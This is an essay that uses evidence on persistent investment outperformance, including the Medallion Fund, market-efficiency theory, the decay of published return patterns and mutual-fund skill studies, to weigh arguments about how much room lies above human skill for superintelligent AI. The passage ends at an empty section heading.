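# Persistent outperformance in financial markets as evidence about how much room there is above human skill

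## What markets can show about the room above human skill

Financial markets are among the most crowded contests of skill. Investors with large staffs and budgets try to work out which shares, bonds or commodities are mispriced, and trade against one another based on their conclusions. Most professional investors do not beat the market for long. Swedroe reports in *Active Management’s Persistent Failure* that over the 20 years to 2025, 95% of American stock funds trailed a market index, a published basket of securities that represents the market as a whole. Yet the Medallion Fund of the American firm Renaissance Technologies beat the market by a wide margin for three decades. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that its returns averaged 66% a year before fees.

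The pair matters to people who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence. A common argument is that AI systems far more intelligent than people would come to control the future because they would gain power and resources more easily than we do. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists gaps in this argument, including that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. She points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far from domination.

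Financial markets look like a good place to test how much room there is above human skill. If extra skill earns little against able, alert rivals, superhuman intelligence may bring less power than some people fear. But if one firm could profit for thirty years from opportunities that thousands of clever competitors missed, then those competitors fell far short of what was possible, and something cleverer than the firm might find even more.

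### Headroom and depth

Headroom is Grace's word for the room for improvement above the best human performance at a task. Some tasks have almost none because people already do them about as well as possible. No machine will win more often at tic-tac-toe than the best human players, or solve Rubik's cubes much more reliably. In other tasks, people have already achieved most of the possible value. Grace puts forks at 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer has only the last 5% to work on. Still other tasks have little headroom because they are so complicated that, past some point, better thinking doesn't improve performance. The weather is a chaotic system, and Grace doubts that an AI could forecast it much further ahead than people can. Prices could turn out to be similarly hard to forecast.

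She expects plenty of headroom where people use clumsy methods, and where results depend on speed and speed depends on thinking time. Her example of a clumsy method is mental arithmetic. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so one could have guessed before calculators existed that a machine would do far better. She also expects plenty of headroom in competitive tasks, because an edge over an opponent stays valuable however good both sides become, although a zero-sum contest produces no extra value in total. In the domains that matter for AI risk, she guesses that there is a lot of headroom, "but it isn't obvious".

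Game players measure a game's depth by counting the distinct levels of skill between a novice and the best possible play. The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) does this with a skill chain. The chain starts with the best player in the world, followed by someone whom that player beats 75% of the time, then someone whom the second player beats 75% of the time, and so on down to an absolute beginner. The longer the chain, the deeper the game. In chess, a gap of 200 points on the Elo rating scale gives the stronger player about a 75% chance of winning. Ratings run from about zero for a beginner to about 2,800 for the best human, so the chain has about 14 steps. The same article guesses at 40 for Go and 8 for checkers.

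A chain of human players ends at the best human, and headroom is the range of possible skill above that point. We know that chess has a good deal of headroom because programs such as Stockfish beat every human player. Chess is the natural contrast for markets because it is a deep game in which the strongest people once seemed close to the limit, until machines showed that better play was possible.

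However, this measure is less reliable than it looks, in ways that matter for markets. In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) define depth with a 60% win rate instead of 75%. A step is then only about 70 Elo points wide, and the same 2,800 points of chess would hold about 40 steps. They also warn that depth depends on which players are counted. With no restriction, the measure becomes meaningless, because one can invent a long line of players, each built to resign to the next.

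Luck is a bigger problem for measuring depth. Cauwet and colleagues give poker a depth of 1 or 2 and backgammon about 4, while the Gammon Press gives both 8. Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as one contest. The Gammon Press counts four or five hours of play, which in backgammon means a match to 25 points, and the luck of single games partly cancels over that time. The forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* illustrates this with "deca-chess", in which the winner is whoever wins more of ten chess games. By the chain measure deca-chess is deeper than chess, though players need no new knowledge. The measured depth of a game with a lot of chance can therefore go from shallow to deep when a contest is a thousand rounds instead of one.

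### How investors keep score

A fund pools the money of many investors, and a manager invests it for them. A passive fund, or index fund, holds the securities in an index in the same proportions as the index. The best-known index, the S&P 500, covers 500 leading American companies and weights each by its market value, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Factsheet S&P 500* (2025). An active manager departs from the index's proportions, usually because they believe some securities are mispriced.

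Suppose an active fund's investments gain 12% in an average year, which is its gross return. If the manager charges 1.5%, the investors keep a net return of 10.5%. The relevant comparison is with what they could have earned without the manager. Suppose short-term government debt, the usual stand-in for a risk-free investment, pays 4%, the market returns 9%, and the fund's shares rise and fall 1.2 times as much as the market. Anyone could copy that exposure by borrowing a little and buying an index fund, and could expect to earn 4 + 1.2 × (9 − 4) = 10%. Alpha is the part of the fund's return that such copying does not explain, here 2 percentage points gross and half a point net. Analysts usually also subtract the effect of known styles, such as favoring small companies. Alpha is the closest thing finance has to a measure of skill, but luck can produce it too, especially over a few years.

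Volatility is the scatter of returns around their average, expressed as a standard deviation. If this fund's volatility is 13 points a year, its net return falls between −2.5% and 23.5% in about two years out of three. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility, which here gives (10.5 − 4) / 13, or 0.5. If returns follow a bell curve, a fund with a ratio of 0.5 does worse than the risk-free investment in about three years out of ten. A fund with a ratio of 2 does so about once in 44 years, so a high Sharpe ratio over a long record is hard to attribute to luck.

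The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it. The economist Eugene Fama stated it in its standard form in 1970. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that competition pushes prices to reflect information. A trader who sees a neglected sign that an asset is worth more buys it, and the buying raises its price. Fama distinguished weak, semi-strong and strong forms of the hypothesis, which the encyclopedia article *Efficient-market hypothesis* sorts by the kind of information prices are said to reflect.

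- In the weak form, nobody can predict future returns from past prices or, as Econlib adds, from other market data such as trading volume.
- In the semi-strong form, prices reflect everything public, company accounts and news included.
- In the strong form, prices reflect private information as well, so that even an insider has no edge.

Each form contains the one before it. A market could therefore pass the weak test and still pay a good reader of accounts.

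### Sharpe's arithmetic

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) explains part of active managers' poor record using only basic arithmetic, without any hypothesis about information. Sharpe calls investors passive if they hold every security in a market in proportion to its value, and active otherwise.

Suppose passive investors own $400 billion of a $1,000 billion market and active investors own the other $600 billion. Over a year the market gains 10%, or $100 billion. The passive investors own 40% of every security, so they gain $40 billion, or 10%. The active investors gain the remaining $60 billion, which is also 10%. The two returns must be equal because the two groups together own the whole market.

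If one active manager with $200 billion earns 15%, or $30 billion, the other active investors earn the remaining $30 billion on their $400 billion, a return of 7.5%. The manager beats the market by $10 billion, and the others trail it by the same amount. If active investing costs 1% a year and passive investing 0.1%, the average active dollar earns 9% after costs and the average passive dollar earns 9.9%.

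The average active dollar would fail to beat the market whether active investors were all unskilled or all brilliant, just as the average score in a chess tournament is half a point per game whoever enters. This failure is therefore not evidence that skill is useless or that professionals are near the limit of what is possible. To learn about either, one has to ask whether the same people keep winning.

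The arithmetic also caps how much a manager can gain by beating the market. In the example, the passive investors lose nothing to the brilliant manager. Every dollar by which that manager beats the market comes from other active investors, who can switch to an index fund.

Sharpe's result is about the average dollar, which is easy to confuse with the average manager. He allows that some managers can beat passive investing after costs, provided they run a minority of the active money, and that professionals as a group could do so if amateurs lost enough to them. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 67% of the large-cap American accounts that managers ran for institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, even before fees. That is consistent with Sharpe's arithmetic, since a few large winners can balance many small losers and the count leaves out many active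 investors.

*Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) raises a serious objection to the equality itself, which assumes a market portfolio that never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers change their lists, so even passive investors have to trade regularly. Active managers can gain by taking the other side of those trades, and as a group they can then be worth a fee. Sharpe partly recognized this, since a footnote in his article assumes that passive managers buy before the period starts and sell only after it ends. Pedersen's correction seems right. It means that the contest is not exactly zero-sum, though one manager's gain over the market is still largely a loss to somebody else.

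### Rank, reward and prediction

The question "Is the market a deep game?" combines three questions: whether one trader can reliably outdo another, how much money that superiority brings, and how much of future prices anyone can foresee. Chess players seldom need to separate rank, reward and prediction in this way, because the better player gets the point. In markets, the answer to one question may not settle the others.

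A trader can reliably outperform others while predicting only slightly better than chance. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades, as Whyte recounts. Ignoring costs, a trader with that hit rate who made independent bets of equal size would have only a slightly better than even chance of being ahead after a hundred bets. That chance would rise to about 93% after 10,000 bets, and after a million the chance of being behind would be negligible. Someone who judged market skill by single trades would find hardly any, and a skill chain built on single trades would not have one full step. Over a year of trading, however, the same small edge can put its owner above nearly everyone, which is another example of the deca-chess effect.

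A trader can also hold a secure lead over her rivals and still earn little. If a mispricing is worth $1,000 a day in total, a trader who always reaches it first earns $1,000 a day. A rival with twice her ability could take that income from her but would earn no more from it. Low income among the top traders in one part of the market is therefore weak evidence that the traders there are equally good.

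*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, treats market prices as a rare real example of something that outperforms almost any individual at prediction. Prices can be wrong, but they are efficient relative to a given person in the sense that the person cannot tell whether they are too high or too low. The supplement compares this with the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. An amateur who thinks Carlsen has blundered should first doubt their own analysis, even though Carlsen does make losing moves against the chess engine Stockfish.

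If that is the right way to read efficiency, then most professionals' failure to beat the market shows that prices are efficient relative to those professionals, with the data and tools they had. It does not show whether the remaining errors in prices are unpredictable at any level of intelligence or follow patterns that people have mostly been too slow or too few to find. Medallion's record, if the reported figures are right, strongly suggests that some of the errors did follow such patterns.

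## How competition removes predictable profit

Trading on a pattern in prices tends to destroy the pattern. Suppose shares in a maker of medical devices trade at $20. An analyst at a hedge fund notices in a public database that a regulator has approved the company's new product. She works out, correctly, that the shares are now worth $22, and she buys. Her order raises the price because the shares offered at the lowest prices sell first. Suppose, for simplicity, that every 100,000 shares she buys add $1 to the price, and that she pays the final price for the whole order. If she buys 100,000 shares, she pays $21 each and gains $1 a share, or $100,000. A bigger order would earn less, because 150,000 shares would cost $21.50 each and she would make only $75,000.

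A second trader who reads the same database an hour later finds the shares at $21. His best order is for 50,000 shares at $21.50, and he makes $25,000. The third trader makes $6,250. Each new trader closes half of the remaining gap and earns a quarter as much as the one before, so the tenth makes about 38 cents. The hundredth makes nothing, although she has understood the news as well as the first. Her trading record would look the same as that of somebody who cannot read the database. Profits from this kind of trading, which finance people loosely call arbitrage, depend on how far ahead of other people a trader is, as well as on being right.

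Real traders split up their orders, so the first to arrive can usually keep more than in this example. They also work hard to arrive first. If Anyone Builds It describes competition down to the millisecond, and also mentions friends of Yudkowsky and Soares who made good money by predicting, before others did, how stocks would react to the COVID lockdowns. So traders can be early by thinking better as well as by having faster machines.

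If finding and checking the approval takes $5,000 of staff time, the first three traders still cover that cost. The fourth would make about $1,560 from the trade, so he does better to stay out. The price stops at $21.75, leaving 25 cents of mispricing that anyone could discover by spending $5,000.

### Why some mispricing has to remain

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) gives a general argument that prices cannot fully reflect information that costs money to obtain. If prices revealed everything research could find, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who only looked at the price, so traders would have a reason to stop paying for it. But if nobody did research, prices would no longer contain what it would have found, and anyone who paid for it could profit, so neither situation can last.

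A market between these two extremes can last. In their model, the value of a risky asset has two parts, one that traders can pay to learn and one that nobody can learn. Some traders pay. The others try to infer the learnable part from the price, but they only partly succeed because the supply of the asset also varies at random. A low price might mean bad news, or it might mean that many holders needed cash that day. The informed traders profit because the others can't be sure which.

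As more traders do research, each researcher gains less, for two reasons. Their trading makes the price more informative, so traders who do no research learn more from it. More researchers also split the gains from trading against fewer uninformed traders. Traders switch between the two groups until, in equilibrium, both do equally well after the cost of research.

Grossman and Stiglitz derive an exact version for traders who all dislike risk to the same degree, with uncertainties that follow bell curves:

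(variance of the asset's value for someone who sees only the price) / (variance for someone who has done the research) = e^(2ac)

Here c is the cost of research and a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. Suppose the learnable and unlearnable parts each have a variance of 1, research costs 50 cents, and a is 0.1 per dollar. The right side is then e^0.1, or about 1.105. A researcher faces only the unlearnable variance of 1, while everyone else faces 1.105. The extra 0.105 is the part of the learnable variance that the price doesn't reveal, so the price reveals nearly 90% of what researchers know. The hidden part would be 22% if research cost a dollar and 1% if it cost 5 cents.

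More random buying and selling makes research more profitable, which attracts researchers until the extra profit is gone. In this example, if the supply of the asset varies with a standard deviation of one share per trader, 29% of traders do research. If the standard deviation is two shares, 58% do, and the price reveals exactly as much as before. Within the model, then, a market with many people trading for poor reasons isn't necessarily easier to beat than a market with few.

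Researchers in this equilibrium end up no better off than people who do nothing, but that doesn't put a ceiling on what intelligence can earn. The model assumes that all traders are alike and can buy the same information at the same cost. The remaining mispricing is too small to cover that cost, but a single newcomer who could do the same research for 5 cents instead of 50 would be 45 cents better off than everyone else. A newcomer who could learn some of what Grossman and Stiglitz treat as unlearnable, a case their model doesn't cover, might do much better than that.

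In the model, cheaper information makes prices more informative. In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, Simonian (2026) doubts that this will hold as large language models make information cheaper to process. He argues that cheaper processing also leads traders to find more false patterns, and that traders who rely on similar language models may end up predicting one another instead of the economy. His worry seems reasonable, but his argument is mostly theoretical. In the past, patterns in stock returns have generally shrunk as information and trading became cheaper.

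### What happened to published patterns

Finance journals are a good record of this because they publish trading patterns on a known date. Typically, companies with some characteristic, such as high profits or a recent rise in share price, have had higher stock returns afterward. To measure the pattern, researchers form a long-short portfolio. They buy, say, the fifth of stocks that rank best on the characteristic and sell short the fifth that rank worst, which means borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later. The portfolio's return is the first group's return minus the second's.

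McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), rebuilt 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. The average long-short return was 0.582% a month during the years the original studies covered, 0.402% between the end of those years and publication, and 0.264% after publication. When they compared each predictor with its own earlier record, they estimated that returns were 26% lower after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication.

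McLean and Pontiff's argument depends on the middle period, which lasted 56 months on average. If a pattern was a fluke found by testing many candidates, it should vanish as soon as the original data end, before the paper is published. Flukes can therefore explain at most the 26% decline in that period. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern from the paper and traded on it. If the returns had been a fair reward for taking risks, publication should not have reduced them.

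Other findings fit this account. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and short sellers concentrated more on those that were overpriced according to the predictor. Returns fell most for the patterns that had looked most profitable. The estimated drop after publication was still 53% when McLean and Pontiff removed every effect common to all predictors in a given month, so a general decline over the years doesn't seem to explain the result. While the study was still a draft, McLean told Fortune (2012) that investors read about a strategy and trade on it, which moves prices and makes the strategy less profitable.

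Some researchers suspect that many of the patterns never existed. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) cites a replication by Hou and others of 452 published patterns, in which 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance and 82% failed a stricter test that accounts for the number of patterns researchers have tried.

Others question whether publication caused the decline. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to form about 29,000 ratios from companies' accounts without using any theory, then selected those that predicted returns in the same years as a published study. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mechanical ones kept 51%. Journals had not published most of these ratios, so publication is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But the best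 mechanical ratios covered the same themes as academic papers, such as investment and share issues, so people who traded on the papers may have reduced the returns from the mechanical ratios too. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) similarly argues that a fall in returns after publication is not enough to show that crowding by investors caused it.

Chen and colleagues ran their search on data from 1963 to 1980, when journals had published only about half a dozen of the predictors. The 20 strongest kinds of ratio earned as much on average from 1981 to 2004 as they had before 1981. Their returns dropped only after 2004, to about 40% of the original level. A crude search of public accounts in 1980 would thus have found patterns that professional investors left in place for more than twenty years. These returns are before trading costs, which were high at the time, and such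 a search was not cheap in 1980. Even so, a good deal of predictable return seems to have been available to anyone who had the computers and the idea.

Much less is available now from the same source. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examines about 200 published patterns and splits the results by period and company size. The table gives the median long-short return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month.

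| | All stocks | Larger stocks (about the top 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| From 2006 | 19 | 7 |

Seven basis points a month is about 1% a year, which even small trading costs would use up. That return may also be mostly luck. If every pattern were worthless, their t-statistics (average return divided by its standard error) would still have a variance of 1 by chance. Among larger stocks after 2005 the variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of the spread reflects real differences between patterns. Correcting for this reduces the best pattern's return from 66 basis points a month to 6. Chen and Welch conclude that the patterns were real and that investors' trading has removed them. This conflicts with the replication by Hou and others on how many patterns existed in the first place, but either way little is left for somebody who trades larger companies using published research.

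Chen and Welch say their result doesn't extend to firms with private data, or to methods that use machine learning to combine many patterns. Daily profits from older patterns had nearly vanished by the early 2000s, but *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports one possible exception, an AI system whose forecasts earned alpha from day to day in 2025 and 2026. The record is short, and the early advantage of AI-driven hedge funds has faded before.

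### Why known mispricings can last

McLean and Pontiff found that returns fell less for stocks that were costly to trade or had large price swings that a trader could not offset with other holdings. Traders can know about such a mispricing and still not trade on it. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explain in *The Limits of Arbitrage* how this can happen even when the trade looks almost free of risk.

Their example uses futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Two contracts are for the same German government bonds, but one sells for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and puts up 6,500 marks as a deposit. If both prices move to 242,500, she collects 5,000 marks. But suppose the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000. The exchange then demands 5,000 marks from her at once.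 The two prices must still meet in the end, so she will profit if she can find the money. If she can't, she has to close the trade at a loss.

Arbitrageurs have trouble finding the money because most of them invest for other people. Their clients usually can't judge the trades, so they go by recent results and may withdraw money after a loss, just when the mispricing is largest. In a numerical example by Shleifer and Vishny, an asset is certain to be worth $1 in the end, but without arbitrageurs, pessimistic traders would push its price down to 70 cents. Arbitrageurs put their entire 20 cents into the asset and hold the price at 90 cents. Then the pessimism deepens, so that without arbitrageurs the price would be 60 cents. If the arbitrageurs still had 20 cents to invest, they could hold it at 80 cents. But they have lost money and some clients leave, so they have only about 16 cents, and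 the price falls to 76 cents. Anyone who buys at that price is certain to gain 31%, but the arbitrageurs, who know this, now own about 4% less of the asset than before.

A fund can limit the problem by restricting withdrawals, and Shleifer and Vishny accept that traders using their own money could step in. They doubt that enough of them would, because each kind of arbitrage takes specialized knowledge, and the people who have it are likely to be in financial trouble at the same time. They also expect older funds with a good reputation to earn more in the long run than new ones, because their clients are more patient after a loss.

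A mispricing that lasts for years is weak evidence that nobody has noticed it. Some of the reward for correcting it goes to investors who can wait, and a cleverer trader with impatient clients would face the same withdrawals as a less clever one. She might still do better if she could predict when the price would correct, or how much further it would move from fair value first.

### The paradox of skill

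When rivals have similar information and methods, differences in their results come mostly from luck. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the idea came from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wondered why no baseball player since Ted Williams in 1941 had got a hit in more than 40% of his official turns at bat over a major league season. Gould's answer was that better recruitment and coaching had raised the general standard and narrowed the gaps between players, so the best hitters no longer stood so far above the rest.

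A simple formula shows what this does to persistence, the tendency of past winners to go on winning. FutureBlind's *How to separate luck and skill* gives the starting point: the variance of results equals the variance of skill plus the variance of luck. Suppose a manager's result each year is her skill, which stays the same, plus luck, which is independent from year to year. The only thing that two years' results have in common is skill, so the correlation between them is

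skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance)

Suppose skill differs between managers with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points a year, and luck has a standard deviation of 8. The correlation between managers' returns in one year and the next is then 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.20, so a manager who beats the average by 10 points this year should expect to beat it by 2 points next year. If the standard deviation of skill narrows to 1 point, the correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 64), or about 0.015, and the same 10-point lead predicts a lead of only 0.15 points next year.

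Small differences in skill also take a very long time to detect. Luck partly averages out over several years, so skill explains more of the differences between managers as their records get longer. Skill explains half of the differences after 4 years if the skill spread is 4 points, but only after 64 years, longer than nearly any career, if the spread is 1 point.

The formula doesn't include the average level of skill. If every manager became 20 points better at analyzing companies, measured on the same scale, the correlation would stay at 0.015, and the average manager's return relative to the market wouldn't improve either, because of Sharpe's arithmetic. Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. Swedroe cites research by Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor estimating that the average fund manager's skill rose from −5 basis points a month in 1979 to +13 later, but funds' results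 against the market didn't improve to match.

So persistence would be low if no manager had any skill, but also if all managers were excellent and about equally skilled. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the competition among managers, such as the mechanical search of accounts from 1980, which found returns that the professionals of the time had not captured.

Low persistence is also weak evidence about how a far better newcomer would do. If the skill of 999 managers varied by 1 point, a newcomer with skill 20 points above the average and the same luck as everyone else would beat the average manager in more than 99 years out of 100, at least until she ran out of mispricings to trade on. But adding her would raise the correlation across all 1,000 managers only from 0.015 to about 0.02, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation would probably not notice her.

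## Do professional managers beat the market persistently?

Researchers test for persistence by ranking funds on their results in one period and following them through the next. This test can mislead if they ignore funds that closed or mistake a popular investing style for skill.

Funds with poor records are more likely to close or merge into other funds. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues) found that 23% of the American stock funds in the bottom quarter over the five years to 2020 closed or merged within the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. A database that lists only today's funds therefore leaves out many of the worst records, so careful researchers rank every fund that existed at the start of the period.

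Style is harder to account for. In a year when small companies' shares do well, funds that specialize in small companies top the ranking. If those shares do well again the next year, the same funds top it again, even if their managers picked stocks at random. Researchers try to remove this effect by comparing alphas instead of returns.

Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945–1964*, was the first to measure alpha for a large group of funds, adjusting only for exposure to the market. The 115 American mutual funds he studied trailed the return expected from their market exposure by about 1.1 percentage points a year after expenses, and by about 0.4 points with expenses added back. He found very little evidence that any individual fund had done better than expected from chance. Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2019), in *Challenging the Conventional Wisdom on Active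 Management*, trace the belief that active management creates no value for investors to a literature that began with Jensen and culminated in Carhart's work.

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, studied 1,892 funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. Each January he sorted them into ten groups by their return over the past year, then tracked the groups' returns over the next year. The top group beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points a year. But 4.6 of those points came from the kinds of stocks the funds held, especially from momentum, the tendency of stocks that rose over the past year to keep doing well for a while. A fund that happens to own last year's best stocks tops the ranking, and if it keeps them, momentum lifts its return for part of the next year too. Differences in expenses and trading costs explained another 1.7 points.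 Most of the remaining persistence was among the very worst funds, which kept doing badly.

Carhart's adjustment for momentum seems to remove mostly luck. He found that funds that deliberately followed momentum did not earn higher returns from it, so the winners mostly seem to have held the right stocks by accident. The adjustment could still remove some skill, because momentum became well known among academics only in 1993, and a manager who exploited it in 1975 had found something most rivals had missed. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, report that even the persistence Carhart had explained away is missing from later data.

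### Luck among a thousand managers

Bill Miller ran Legg Mason Value Trust, an American stock fund that beat the S&P 500 in every calendar year from 1991 to 2005. If each year were a fair coin toss, a given fund would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of winning fifteen times in a row. But Miller became famous because of the streak, so it should be judged by the chance that any manager would have one. If the results of 1,000 funds were decided this way for 40 years, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one fund would win fifteen years in a row.

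The one-in-three figure depends heavily on the assumption that a fund has a 50% chance of beating the index each year. Fewer than half of funds beat the index in most years, and if the chance is 40%, the figure falls to less than 2%. So it is premature to say that luck was bound to produce a record like Bill Miller's.

Even if Miller was skilled, he needed a lot of luck to beat the index fifteen years in a row. The information ratio, which is average alpha divided by the volatility of alpha, measures how steadily a manager beats a benchmark. A manager whose alpha averages 1.5 percentage points a year with a volatility of 5 points has a ratio of 0.3. If her results follow a bell curve, she beats the index in about 62% of years, and her chance of fifteen straight wins is about 1 in 1,400. Suppose one manager in twenty is that good and the rest have an even chance of beating the index each year.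 Then a fifteen-year streak raises the probability that a manager is skilled from 5% to about 56%. Miller's streak ended in 2006, and in 2008 his fund lost 55% while the S&P 500 lost 37%.

### Simulating an industry without skill

Comparing the number of funds with high alphas to the number luck would produce is more informative than looking at one manager's streak. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) attempted this comparison in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, using 1,788 American stock funds that had existed for at least five years between 1975 and 2002. They estimated that luck alone would have given nine of these funds an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 funds had one. They concluded that a sizable minority of managers picked stocks well enough to more than cover their costs, and that the best tenth continued to do well.

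Their method, the bootstrap, uses real returns to simulate a fund industry. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, applied a different version to 3,156 funds over 273 months, from 1984 to 2006.

1. Estimate each fund's alpha from its actual returns, adjusting for the market and for the size and style of the companies it holds.
2. Subtract that alpha from every month's return. Each fund keeps its real ups and downs, but its true alpha is now exactly zero.
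3. Draw 273 months at random from the record, allowing repeats, and use the same months for every fund.
4. Estimate every fund's alpha again from the shuffled months. Some funds now look brilliant and others hopeless, purely by luck.
5. Repeat the draw 10,000 times, and compare the average spread of results with the real one.

Fama and French compare the t-statistics of funds' alphas, because a high alpha is weaker evidence of skill if the fund's returns are erratic. A true alpha of zero after fees means that a manager has just enough skill to cover all costs. It means just enough skill to cover trading costs if the fees in the fund's published expenses are added back. The table gives their results at several percentiles. A fund at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of the others.

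| Percentile of funds | t-statistic if true alpha is zero | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, only the top 2% or 3% of funds did as well as funds of the same rank in simulations where every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percentage points a year for as long as they were in the data. Most clients would take that as proof of talent, but the fund at that rank did even better in about 92% of the simulations.

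Before fees, the actual results vary more than luck can easily explain, at both the top and the bottom, so some managers seem to have been good and others bad. Fama and French then added skill to the simulations until they matched the real spread. The best match was a bell curve of true alphas centered on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, though values from 0.75 to 1.75 were plausible. With a standard deviation of 1.25, about one fund in six would have a true alpha above 1.25 points before fees, and about one in forty would have more than 2.5.

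That is a modest amount of skill, and it is hard to distinguish from luck. Even with a fund's whole history, the typical error in its estimated alpha was 3.4 percentage points a year. By the last section's formula, skill accounts for only about 12% of the variance in measured alphas. If a fund beat its benchmark by 5 points a year before fees, we should expect it to do so by only about 0.6 points a year in future. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites a similar estimate by Cornell, who attributes about 92% of the variation in funds' annual performance to noise.

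Kosowski and colleagues found much more skill after fees than Fama and French did because they simulated each fund's luck separately, whereas Fama and French used the same months for all funds in each simulation. Many funds hold similar stocks, so a good run in software companies, for example, gives dozens of them high alphas at once. If a simulation treats each fund's luck as independent, such a cluster looks nearly impossible, and a researcher may mistake it for skill. In Kosowski and colleagues' study, the actual result at the 95th percentile was higher than in more than 99% of simulations. When Fama and French used common months on the same period, it was higher than in 82%, and when they also included funds with short histories, 68%.

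However, Fama and French's method may be too strict. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial data in which they had decided which funds were skilled. When they gave 5% of funds a high information ratio of 0.75 over five years, Fama and French's method detected the presence of skill at most 15% of the time. The method of Kosowski and colleagues reported skill far too often when no fund had it. In some tests on data covering 1984 to 2018, its false alarm rate was around 40% when it should have been 10%.

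The problem comes from funds with short histories. If a fund existed for only 23 of the 273 months, a random draw may include it for as few as 11, and estimates from so few months are often extreme. This overstates the effect of luck, so the test sets too high a threshold for real funds to show skill. Harvey and Liu corrected for this and got results between those of the two earlier studies. I would guess that the 1.25-point estimate of the spread of skill is somewhat low for the same reason, though Harvey and Liu did not test this.

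Even the corrected method detected the skilled funds only 22% of the time in the five-year data. The highest t-statistic averaged 2.94 among the skilled funds and 2.65 among the far more numerous unskilled funds. Real funds may therefore have a good deal of skill even when a test like this finds none.

The same problem affects a third method. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated how many funds have zero alpha after costs from the least remarkable records. They calculated each fund's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if its true alpha were zero. Funds with zero alpha have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 40% of them should be above 0.6, where funds with real alpha should be rare. If 300 out of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.6, then about 300 / 0.4 = 750 funds have zero alpha. At the usual two-sided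 5% level, about 19 of these (2.5%) would have a significantly positive result by luck. If 25 funds have such a result, only about 6 of them are likely to be skilled.

Barras and colleagues estimated that about 75% of 2,076 funds had zero alpha, 24% had negative alpha and less than 1% were skilled. They found a larger share of skilled funds before 1996. In their account, most managers have just enough skill to cover their funds' costs.

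The method's weak point is its assumption that funds with real alpha rarely have high p-values. If 100 funds each have a true alpha as large as the typical error in measuring it, about 25 will have p-values above 0.6 by bad luck, and the method will then count 25 / 0.4, or about 63, as having zero alpha. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) found an error of about this size in simulations, where the method misclassified 65% of funds whose true alpha was 2 points above or below zero. In a 2022 reply, Barras and colleagues used different assumptions and data up to 2018 and put the error at 32%, which means the method would still miss many skilled managers.

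Researchers disagree less about whether evidence of skill has weakened over time. Kosowski and colleagues found weaker evidence after 1990. Alpha Architect's *Can mutual fund stars still pick stocks?* summarizes a replication by Riley, who got similar results for 1975 to 2002 but found no skill beyond costs from 2003 to 2017. Fama and French suggest that the skilled managers may have lost their edge, left for better-paid work at hedge funds, or become harder to detect among many mediocre newcomers. The paradox of skill would produce the same trend without anyone getting worse. So would investors moving money to good managers until their advantage is gone. Consistent with this, *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), which measures skill in dollars instead of percentages, finds differences that last as long as ten years.

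### The S&P scorecards and their critics

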